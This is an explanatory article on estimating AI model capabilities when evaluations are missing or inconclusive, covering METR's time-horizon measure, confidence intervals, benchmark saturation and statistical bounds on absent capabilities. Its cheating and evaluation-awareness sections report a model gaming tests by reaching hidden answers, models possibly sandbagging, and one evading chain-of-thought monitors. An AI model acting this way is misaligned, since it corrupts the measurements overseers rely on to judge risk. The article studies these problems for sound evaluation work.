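# Estimating AI capabilities between evaluations and after inconclusive results

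## What a capability evaluation measures, and why gaps open between evaluations

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do when it has suitable tools, prompts and effort. Testers give the model a fixed set of tasks, such as repairing a faulty program or answering questions about laboratory work, and record how many it completes. AI developers test their own most advanced models, and a few outside organisations test them too, both to compare products and to check for dangerous abilities. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes tests for abilities that would help someone to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or to automate sophisticated cyberattacks or AI research.

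Several developers have made promises that depend on these tests. In published safety frameworks, they name capability thresholds, which are levels of capability at which the developer says a model needs stronger safeguards. One typical threshold is the ability to significantly help people with only basic technical training make such a weapon. An evaluation should show whether a model has reached the threshold.

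An evaluation covers one model, on one set of tasks, at one date. New models arrive before outside testers have evaluated them, and some evaluations are inconclusive. People still have to make decisions about release and safeguards, so they use a capability estimate, which is a statement of how capable a model is and how uncertain that judgment is. The estimate may rest on direct measurement or on inference from other evidence.

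### The 50% time horizon

The main example here is the 50% time horizon, a measurement published by METR, an independent non-profit evaluator in Berkeley, California. Most benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) yield a percentage, and nobody can say how 63% on one compares with 40% on another. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed a unit that has meaning outside the test, the time a skilled human takes to do the task. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which a fitted curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

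The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In one very short task, the model picks out which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and rewriting a trading program to run some thirty times faster takes eight hours. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks against the clock and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a failure. To these results METR fits the curve

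probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable.

The formula is easier to handle as odds, since the odds of success come to (h/t)^β. Take a model with h of 120 minutes and β of 1. On a 30-minute task its odds are 120/30, or 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. On a 120-minute task they are even, and on an eight-hour task they are 1 to 4, or 20%. This model's 80% time horizon, the task length at which it should succeed four times in five, is therefore 30 minutes. Setting the odds to 4 and solving for t gives the general rule:

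80% time horizon = h(1/4)^(1/β).

If h stays at 120 minutes but the slope flattens to 0.6, the 80% horizon drops to about 12 minutes, while the chance of success on the eight-hour task rises to about 30%. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ considerably in reliability. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between roughly 0.8 and 1. The drop is closer to tenfold for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR gave the model a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, and its other figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

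METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, corrects two common misreadings. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human, not how long the AI works, which is usually several times less. The AI's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 (whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes) succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

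### Why a score is only evidence

A model that fails a task may lack the ability, or it may have had a poor prompt, too little time or no access to a tool it needed. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full capability in a test. METR does this on a small practice set, where it chooses a scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and passes results back to it) and fixes spurious failures before testing the model on the separate tasks that count. The choice of scaffold makes some difference. When METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, the current version of its task suite, it also changed its testing software, and its estimate for OpenAI's o3 on identical tasks fell from 94 minutes to 78. That shift is small compared with the other errors. But poor elicitation can only lower a score, so a low score is weaker evidence of inability than a high score obtained without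 cheating is of ability.

The choice of tasks matters more. The same release expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228. Although the models had not changed, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and the estimate for an early version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6.

The fitted curve can even lower a model's score when its performance improves. Strong models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the curve flattens to fit those failures, which lengthens the 50% horizon. When METR replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

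The time a task takes humans is an uneven measure of its difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold jumps. The choice of humans matters too. When Kwa and colleagues tested some of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the AI results matched what the contractors' times would predict.

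METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic marking. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that models manage far shorter tasks in real research than their benchmark horizons suggest. This is a serious objection to using the horizon to forecast job automation, and a weaker objection to using it to measure performance on the tasks in the suite. But Kwa and colleagues offered the horizon as an intuitive measure of real-world capability, while granting that progress might be slower on the tasks that make up a software engineer's job.

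### The confidence interval

METR calculates a 95% confidence interval for each horizon by resampling. The suite's tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks. METR draws families at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks in the same way. It refits the curve to the resampled data to get a new horizon, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. In the January 2026 release, GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes (interval 117 to 480), and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes (interval 170 to 729).

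These intervals are wide, even with over a thousand attempts per model, because repeating a task adds little information. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at a given task all passed or all failed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. The number of different tasks, especially long ones, limits precision. Time Horizon 1.1 has only 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more.

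Much of the error is also common across models. If the long tasks in the suite happen to be easy for AI systems, every model's horizon comes out too high. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the trend across models more than any single model's value.

Resampling cannot detect an error that appears in every resample. METR had timed human attempts for only 5 of those 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It calculates that one in five such estimates is off by more than a factor of four. Correcting for this kind of noise might lower Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%, though METR stresses that this figure is very uncertain. The interval also doesn't account for poor elicitation or unrepresentative tasks.

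### Why gaps open

An evaluation takes time even when the tasks already exist. METR could in theory finish its thousand or so runs on a new model in a day, but the process takes at least one to two weeks because its software breaks, some tasks need repair, and people have to check suspicious runs by hand. Building the test takes far longer. The human timings for the original study came to 2,529 hours of work. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, says that timing people on the main set of tasks cost at least tens of thousands of dollars, possibly low hundreds of thousands, and that creating the tasks cost more.

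METR also skips some releases because its staff is limited. On a version of its page from after May 2026, METR lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as models without a horizon estimate, and warns readers not to treat the measured models as a complete record of the most capable ones. Some gaps are never filled. When METR moved to the new suite, it re-estimated 14 of its 33 earlier models, in part because developers had withdrawn some of the others.

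Developers also use new models internally before releasing them, so evaluations that begin at release miss that period. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI), discusses a METR investigation inside Anthropic. On his account, one could argue from the public models alone that the pace of progress had hardly changed, but not once the unreleased models are included. METR published the investigation with heavy redactions, so outsiders can check little of it.

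Finally, models change faster than tests. A month after METR enlarged its test suite, its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models passed almost everything in it. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026 and warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Nguyen and Fithian, Mythos was still the last point on the chart in October. METR's next broad update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and dealt with public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. From May to November, anyone who wanted a current figure had to estimate one.

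### Estimates of what?

The question "What can AI do now?" may refer to one fixed model, that model's successor, or the best models at a given date. People switch between these meanings, and the same evidence bears on each differently.

An old measurement of a fixed model still holds, apart from measurement error and the chance that someone later finds a better way to elicit the model's abilities. For a successor model, it is only a starting point. METR's estimates were 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, added to its page in December 2025, and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, added in February 2026. The real increase was if anything larger, because the first figure dates from before a March 2026 correction that lowered recent models' values by up to 20%, and the second dates from after it. Anyone who used the older figure for the newer model would have underestimated it by more than a factor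 of two within about two months.

The set of best models changes over time and is drawn from every developer. A new release from any developer can raise the level of capability even if no existing model changes. The set can be defined to include or exclude unreleased models, and an estimate should specify which definition it uses.

### Inconclusive and uninformative results

A result is inconclusive when the model could be on either side of the threshold that matters for a decision. For example, a developer might promise stronger safeguards for any model with a 50% horizon of at least eight hours (480 minutes). Claude Opus 4.5's interval of 170 to 729 minutes contains 480, so the measurement does not settle whether the promise applies. The result is still informative, because it makes a horizon of 20 minutes or a week very implausible.

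An uninformative result is about equally likely whatever the model's capability, so it should barely change the estimate. Suppose a test consists of 66 tasks that each take a person ten seconds, and the model passes them all. If the slope is 1 and the tasks are independent, a model with a two-hour horizon would pass all 66 about 91% of the time, and one with a twenty-hour horizon about 99% of the time. Someone who had thought the two horizons equally likely should now give the longer one a probability of about 52%.

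The difference matters because the remedies differ. A precise measurement close to a threshold is inconclusive but highly informative, and a somewhat larger test of the same kind may settle the question. If a test is too easy, adding more ten-second tasks would help very little, and the tester needs harder ones. Real cases can be hard to classify. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it found that the model's horizon depended heavily on how it counted the model's attempts to cheat.

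### Ways of filling the gap

When a measurement is missing or weak, evaluators can estimate capability in several ways. Bounding keeps the range of capability levels that the available results don't rule out. Persistence uses the last accepted estimate, unchanged, as the current estimate or as the estimate for a similar model. Trend extrapolation extends a line fitted to past measurements to an unmeasured date or model. Prediction from other benchmarks infers the missing score from the model's results on other tests, often through a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. For example, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts that model at 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Combination weighs several kinds of evidence together. METR has adopted this approach for its own risk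 assessments, which were to draw on evaluations, extrapolation, real-world effects and information from the companies, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

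## How evaluations become inconclusive

Some problems widen the range of capability levels that fit an evaluation's results, and the confidence interval shows most of this widening. Others shift the estimate up or down, often without any sign in the interval. The eight-hour threshold from the earlier example is useful for illustrating both, because METR's estimates for the strongest models of early 2026 are close enough to it that an error could change whether a model appears to be above or below it.

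### Too few hard tasks

To put an upper limit on a model's ability, testers need tasks that it fails. Suppose a model passes five out of five tasks that each take a person 20 hours. If the slope is 1 and the tasks are independent, a model with a 20-hour horizon would pass all five about 3% of the time, one with a 100-hour horizon 40% of the time, and one with a 1,000-hour horizon 91% of the time. The five passes are good evidence that the horizon exceeds 20 hours, but they don't set an upper limit, since they fit a 1,000-hour horizon even better than a 100-hour one.

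METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite came close to this position in early 2026. Its longest tasks take people about 30 hours, but only 5 of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for the model's time horizon, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end is a little less than half the estimate, while the upper end is more than five times the estimate. METR's Joel Becker, quoted in Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, recalled the estimate as about 14.5 hours and thought that adding or removing a single task might have changed it to 8 or 20.

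METR's next higher estimate was for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, whose time horizon it could give only as "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. That is at the limit of what METR trusts its suite to measure. Taken at face value, the whole interval lies above eight hours, so the result would settle whether the model had passed the threshold in a promise tied to eight hours, but not in one tied to a 40-hour working week.

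A shortage of hard tasks widens the interval around an estimate, mostly upwards, and adding long tasks narrows it. When METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Adding even longer tasks is expensive, however. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for a month to attempt it.

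METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on a report in The Information, the update put the time horizon of models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week. Testers can also make tasks too hard. In one of the new open-ended tasks, which Newsroom America describes, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. A task that every model fails can't distinguish between the models either, although zero successes do give an upper bound.

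### Saturation on ordinary benchmarks

On a benchmark that yields a percentage, a shortage of hard questions makes the best models' scores bunch together near the maximum. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from history to genetics, was a standard test for language models for several years. When MMLU came out in 2020, the best model scored 43.9%. Since 2024, according to Lee, the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% without cheating. A model that could answer far harder questions would get the same 93%, so anyone who reads the percentage as a measure of ability will underestimate the strongest models.

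To find out how common this is, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that any model seems able to reach. If the top models are indistinguishable at a lower level, they speak of stagnation, because better models may yet spread out. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ and s₅, with the uncertainty in that gap:

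R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n], and saturation index = e^(−R²).

Here n is the number of test questions. The index runs from 0 to 1 and is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those had an index above 0.9.

The formula uses √n where ordinary statistics would use n. Akhtar and colleagues wanted to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results, so they treat a test of 10,000 questions as if it had 100. If the best model scores 92% on such a test and the fifth-best scores 90%, the formula gives an R of about 0.5 and an index of 0.78, which counts as high saturation. With all 10,000 questions, R is about 5 and the index is practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues recalculated their results with the full test sizes, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed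 in the same one of their five bands, although the ranking hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92). The index also doesn't separately check how high the scores are, so a benchmark can count as saturated when the top models are tightly clustered at 40%. The ranking is thus more trustworthy than the figure of 29, and that figure doesn't mean that models have mastered 29 benchmarks.

Benchmark age and test size predicted saturation most consistently in a regression on all the properties together. Age by itself made only a modest difference, and the trend was not statistically significant. About 43% of the benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, so even a fairly new test may no longer separate the best models. Keeping the questions secret did not seem to help, but the sample contained only four private benchmarks, too few to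 rule out a benefit.

### Choices in the analysis

A saturated suite also makes the estimate depend more on how the analyst fits the curve. METR's March 2026 modelling study began with a mistake in the fitting. Until 3 March, the software that fitted the curves chose the horizon h and slope β by maximising a measure of how probable they made the results, minus a penalty of β². Subtracting such a penalty is called regularization, and here it made every curve slightly too shallow.

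A shallower curve lengthens a strong model's 50% horizon because most of its results come from tasks shorter than that horizon. Suppose a model passes 80% of 90-minute tasks. If the curve's slope, β, is 1, the model's 50% horizon is 6 hours. If β is 0.75, the same pass rate implies 9.5 hours. The correction, which removed the penalty, cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The penalty also tended to shorten weak models' horizons, so it made progress look somewhat faster than it was.

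The study then tried eleven other ways of relating success to task length. One gave all models the same slope, another allowed for a small chance of failure on even the easiest task, and several did not assume a fixed curve shape. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. To compare them, METR left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted the model's results on it from the rest. The version with a common slope predicted best. METR's other figures imply that this version puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 8 hours 20 minutes, compared with 11 hours 59 minutes on the standard curve, so the published figure may well have been too high.

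The choice of tasks had an even larger effect on Claude Opus 4.6. About 15% of METR's suite is public, so a developer might have trained a model on those tasks. On the private tasks alone, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon drops to 7 hours 11 minutes, while the horizons of most other models change by only 5 to 10%. Opus 4.6's drop comes almost entirely from removing RE-Bench, a set of five research engineering tasks that are all public. Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at one of these tasks, which Claude Opus 4.5 had always failed.

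Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks by METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. Claude Opus 4.6 also does well on other tasks that, like those in RE-Bench, involve making something run faster or score higher. METR therefore thinks the scores are legitimate and treats the drop as an example of how much a few tasks can matter. That is probably right, but it leaves a problem for anyone applying an eight-hour threshold, because the model is well above the threshold with the five RE-Bench tasks and below it without the public tasks.

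### Errors in the human times

METR estimates that noise in the human times might have inflated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by a large margin, because the highest values in a noisy set tend to be overestimates. A task recorded as taking 20 hours may really take 10, and a model that passes it gets credit for 20. As a rough check, METR reduced every recorded time above eight hours to eight. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by only 10 to 15%, so a handful of extremely long estimates can't be the main reason those horizons are high.

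The larger correction comes from SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". METR added noise to the human times, measured how much the horizon rose, and then extended that relationship backwards to guess what the horizon would be with no noise. The guess is very uncertain. When METR added about as much noise as it believes the times already contain, the effect on the horizon ranged from nothing to an increase of 150%.

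The table shows how the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 changes under the choices that METR examined.

| Analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard curve, all tasks | 11 h 59 min |
| Same slope for every model | about 8 h 20 min |
| Standard curve, corrected for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Standard curve, private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min |

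METR points out that reasonable choices generally produce estimates inside the confidence interval. The estimate in the last row is barely inside it, since the interval begins at 5.3 hours. An analyst could defend any row of the table, and the estimates fall on both sides of eight hours.

All of these changes lower the estimate, but correcting other errors in the human times may raise it. METR averages only the successful human attempts at a task, so if slower people tend to give up, the task looks shorter than it is. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failed attempts into account raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. Including the random uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by only 14%, but a systematic error would have a much larger effect. If METR's timed workers were all unusually fast or unusually slow, by about as much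 as individuals differ from one another, the horizons would shift up or down by a factor of 2.3. The analysis is a pseudonymous blog post with mostly AI-written code, so its exact figures need checking, but it weakens the impression from METR's study that the published horizons can only be too high.

### Cheating

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 failed because the model cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. Sol sometimes obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers. OpenAI had given METR access to the model before release, including its raw chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers. When METR ran Sol on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite, it detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with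 the same kind of scaffold.

METR normally scores a cheating attempt as a failure. Under that rule, Sol's 50% horizon was about 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted cheating attempts as successes, the estimate rose to more than 270 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* equates to nearly seven working weeks. That estimate is far outside the range in which METR trusts its suite, and METR gave no interval for it. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, the upper end of which is more than five years of full-time work.

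The readings differ so much because Sol cheated on some of the long tasks that largely determine the horizon. Once METR discarded those attempts, it had no data for several of those tasks.

Each rule can bias the estimate. Scoring cheating as failure lowers it, because a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to do the task without cheating. Scoring cheating as success raises it, because the model gets credit for work it did not do. Discarding the attempts is neutral only if Sol was as likely to cheat on tasks it could solve as on tasks it couldn't. If a model cheats mainly when it is stuck, discarding those attempts removes likely failures from the data and makes its estimated horizon too long.

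If the threshold is eight hours, whether the result is inconclusive depends on the scoring rule. The interval under the usual rule includes eight hours, but the interval without the cheating attempts is entirely above it. If someone must use one of the three numbers, 11.3 hours is the easiest to defend, as a probable underestimate. It could still be too high, because METR's keyword searches, language models and human reviewers may miss some cheating, which would then count as success. METR also believes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats, so another tester might have measured a different horizon for the same model.

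METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement and relied on other evidence to judge that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. Its agreement with OpenAI required OpenAI to approve the report before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, and warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Broken tasks

A task may be broken because its instructions are confusing, its scoring program has errors, or a model can pass without doing the work. Such faults are common even in carefully built suites. When METR prepared Time Horizon 1.1, it removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of another 40. Of the 60 benchmarks Akhtar and colleagues studied, 40 had documented quality problems, such as wrong answers or overlap with training data.

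An evaluation can make a model look more capable than it is if the model can pass tasks by a trick, or less capable if the grading program rejects correct answers. OpenAI found the second problem in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of software repair, where many of the tasks that models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions. A plateau in scores can then be mistaken for a limit on what models can do.

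The effect of a broken task on METR's fit also depends on the task's length. An impossible eight-hour task lowers the 50% horizon, but an impossible two-minute task may raise a strong model's horizon, as Claude Opus 4.6's occasional failures on easy tasks did. Repairing a short task could therefore lower the estimate. Testers have the most reason to check the shortest and longest tasks.

### Weak elicitation

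Weak elicitation lowers the estimate. METR switched its testing software from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. The change affected GPT-4o even more than o3. On the original tasks, METR put GPT-4o's time horizon at 9.2 minutes under Vivaria and 6.0 minutes under Inspect, about a third lower. On the new suite, the two systems gave nearly the same results for both models (119 minutes under Inspect and 116 under Vivaria for o3). The test compared two competent set-ups by the same organisation, so it provides little evidence of how much a better set-up might have raised the estimates.

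### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell that they are being evaluated, an ability known as evaluation awareness. Its effect on a capability score varies, because a model might try harder, behave as usual or hold back. The main concern is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, which would lower the estimate.

Evaluation awareness is hard to measure. Apollo Research, an AI safety group with early access to GPT-5.6 Sol, found that Sol stated far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. As Transformer explains, Sol may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without saying so. METR's observations favour the second explanation, since it reported that Sol showed substantial situational awareness and reasoned about the evaluation environment. If a model rarely states that it is being tested, that is therefore only weak evidence that it does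 not recognise tests.

Later OpenAI models made the problem worse. In the November 2026 system card (safety report) for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also reported there, in a document thezvi quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that the new model was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. Testers who look for sandbagging in such a model's chain of thought have less evidence to work with.

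Evidence that models actually underperform in capability tests is thinner. Thezvi notes that results on one group of biological tests fell slightly with GPT-6.2, and worries about sandbagging, but mostly as a general concern. The small drop could equally be chance. METR's *Featured Research* lists MALT, a dataset of examples of behaviour that threatens the integrity of evaluations, including sandbagging. Some examples arose naturally and others were prompted, so the dataset can't show how often models hold back unprompted, or how much it lowers their scores.

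If a model did hold back consistently, it would fail the same tasks each time, and running more attempts would not reveal it.

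## What can still be recovered from an uninformative test

When a model fails or passes every attempt in a test, the results can't show exactly how capable it is, but they still put an upper limit on how often it could succeed at such tasks, or how often it could fail if it passed them all. Testers can also examine how far a failed attempt got or how the model reached a correct answer.

### When a model fails every attempt

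Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long run of failures would be surprising, so a tester who sees one can reject the values of p that make it very unlikely. By convention, "very unlikely" means a chance below 5%. The largest p that survives solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

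upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the bound is close to 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

Eight failures in eight attempts give a 95% upper bound of about 31% on the success rate. A model that succeeds 31% of the time would still fail all eight attempts about 5% of the time. To claim a success rate under 1% with the same confidence, a tester needs 299 failures in a row, because 0.99^298 is just above 5% and 0.99^299 is just below it.

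The 5% describes the method, which gives a bound below the model's true rate at most one time in twenty, whatever that rate is. The probability that this model's true rate is under 31% also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

Even a success rate under 1% may be too high if people can keep trying. At 1%, a user who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To show that 100 attempts have at most a 1% chance of producing a success, a tester would need about 30,000 failures in a row.

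### Claiming that a capability is absent

Developers often want to say that a model lacks a dangerous capability. No number of failures can show that p is exactly zero, so the claim needs a threshold rate, p₀, below which the capability counts as absent for practical purposes. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, treat the claim as a one-sided hypothesis test. The tester assumes that the model's success rate is at least p₀, and abandons that assumption only if the model succeeds so rarely that the result would be unlikely at p₀. For k successes in n attempts, the exact condition is

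Σ C(n, i) p₀^i (1 − p₀)^(n − i) ≤ α, summed from i = 0 to k.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i attempts out of n, and α is the accepted chance of wrongly declaring the capability absent. With k = 0 and α = 0.05, the condition reduces to the bound above.

A test can also fail to clear a harmless model. Its power is the chance that it declares the capability absent when the true rate is below the threshold. With a threshold of 1% and 299 attempts, a single success blocks that conclusion, so a model with a true rate of 0.1% passes only 74% of the time. With 473 attempts, the condition allows one success, and the power rises to 92%. For a model with a true rate of 0.5%, the 299-attempt test has a power of only 22%.

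Eight attempts have no power against a 1% threshold. A model exactly at the threshold would fail all eight 92% of the time, so no result could justify the claim that a model's success rate is below 1%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tools to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the evaluations' policy claims. Those models may well lack the capabilities, but the tests were too small to show it.

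Testers can use fewer attempts by checking the evidence as they go. In a sequential probability ratio test, they pick a second, lower rate, say 0.1%, and after every attempt calculate how much more probable the results so far are at 0.1% than at 1%. Each failure multiplies this ratio by about 1.009, and each success divides it by 10. Testers who accept a 5% chance of wrongly declaring the capability absent, and a 10% chance of failing to recognize its absence, declare it absent when the ratio reaches 18 and give up when it falls to about a tenth. If every attempt fails, the test ends after 320 attempts, while the fixed test takes 473. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi put the average reduction at up to 40% when the capability really is absent.

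They also give corrections for testing several capabilities at once. With ten capabilities, the simplest, the Bonferroni correction, cuts the accepted error for each from 5% to 0.5%, which raises the number of failures needed per capability from 299 to 528. A tester needs such a correction when reporting on each capability separately, but not when clearing a model only if all ten tests are clean, because a capability above its threshold already has at most a 5% chance of going undetected in its own test.

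### Why the true limit is usually higher

All these calculations assume independent attempts, but attempts at the same task are far from independent. Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data that a model usually either passes every attempt at a task or fails every one. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes estimating performance on a fixed set of tasks from estimating it on the wider population those tasks came from. Even if we knew the exact success rates on the tested tasks, we would still be uncertain about the untested ones.

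Repeated attempts at the same tasks can provide much less information than attempts at different tasks. Suppose a tester runs ten tasks 30 times each and records 300 failures. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the model's success rate would be about 1%. If the model either always or never solves a given task, the 300 failures amount to only ten observations, and the model could still solve up to 26% of similar tasks. Real cases fall between these extremes. A tester limited to 300 attempts will usually learn more about the wider population of tasks by using 300 different ones.

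Weak elicitation loosens the limit that failures place on a model's capability, and a larger sample can't fix this, because the failures reflect the tester's prompts and tools as well as the model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the security flaws known as buffer overflows. With a better scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it had several.

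Barnett and Thiergart conclude from such cases that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but never upper bounds, since nobody can prove that a better elicitation method doesn't exist. That is correct if "capability" means the most that anyone could get out of the model. For misuse, the relevant limit is lower because, as they grant, evaluators need to consider only what people could elicit. A clean result therefore has some value if the testers are better at elicitation than the likely attackers. It is plausible that they are better than amateurs, but much less plausible that they are better than a state with large resources or anyone who has obtained the model's weights and can train it further. The testers' skill with prompts also may not help if the model deliberately underperforms.

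### Breaking a task into steps

Models rarely succeed at long dangerous tasks, so testing the whole task reveals little. Phuong and colleagues introduced a more efficient method in 2024. They divided each task into milestones and ran the model ten times on each one, starting from a prepared state. On a four-milestone task called "Implement paper", Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra failed all ten attempts at every milestone.

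If a model failed the whole task forty times, its success rate would be below 8.8%, at 97.5% confidence. Forty failures spread over four milestones can support a much lower figure. If each milestone has the same success rate, that rate is at most 8.8% at the same confidence, and the chance of passing all four in a row is at most 0.088^4, or about 1 in 16,600.

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, asked how many attempts such a record covers while the chance of completing the task stays below 1%. They count each try at a milestone as one attempt. If every failure sends the model back to the beginning, the record covers at least 169 attempts (185 by a computer-assisted proof). If the model keeps each milestone it has passed, the record covers only 10, because the model then needs four successes in total rather than four in a row. The second case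 is closer to many real attacks, since an intruder who fails at one step often keeps the access gained so far.

The 1-in-16,600 figure also depends on the chance of success at each milestone staying low regardless of how the model did on earlier ones. If a model occasionally finds an approach that makes every milestone easy, it will tend to pass them all in the same attempt, so its chance of passing all four is about the same as its chance of passing one. If we assume nothing about how results at different milestones are related, forty milestone tests are no more informative than forty tests of the whole task. Prepared starting states may also differ from those a model reaches by itself. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite work by Højmark and colleagues, who found that milestone estimates can understate success on the complete task.

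### How far a failed attempt got

When a model fails at the whole task, the number of steps it completed is still evidence of its capability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, where an attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control of the network. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Before April 2026, no model had finished it. Ten failed runs put a model's completion rate below 26%, and that bound is the same whether the model completed none of the steps or nearly all of them.

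AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average but never finished, while Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of its 10 attempts. Even without the Mythos Preview results, a tester could already have seen from Opus 4.6's step count that it got halfway, which they could not have learned from the 26% bound alone.

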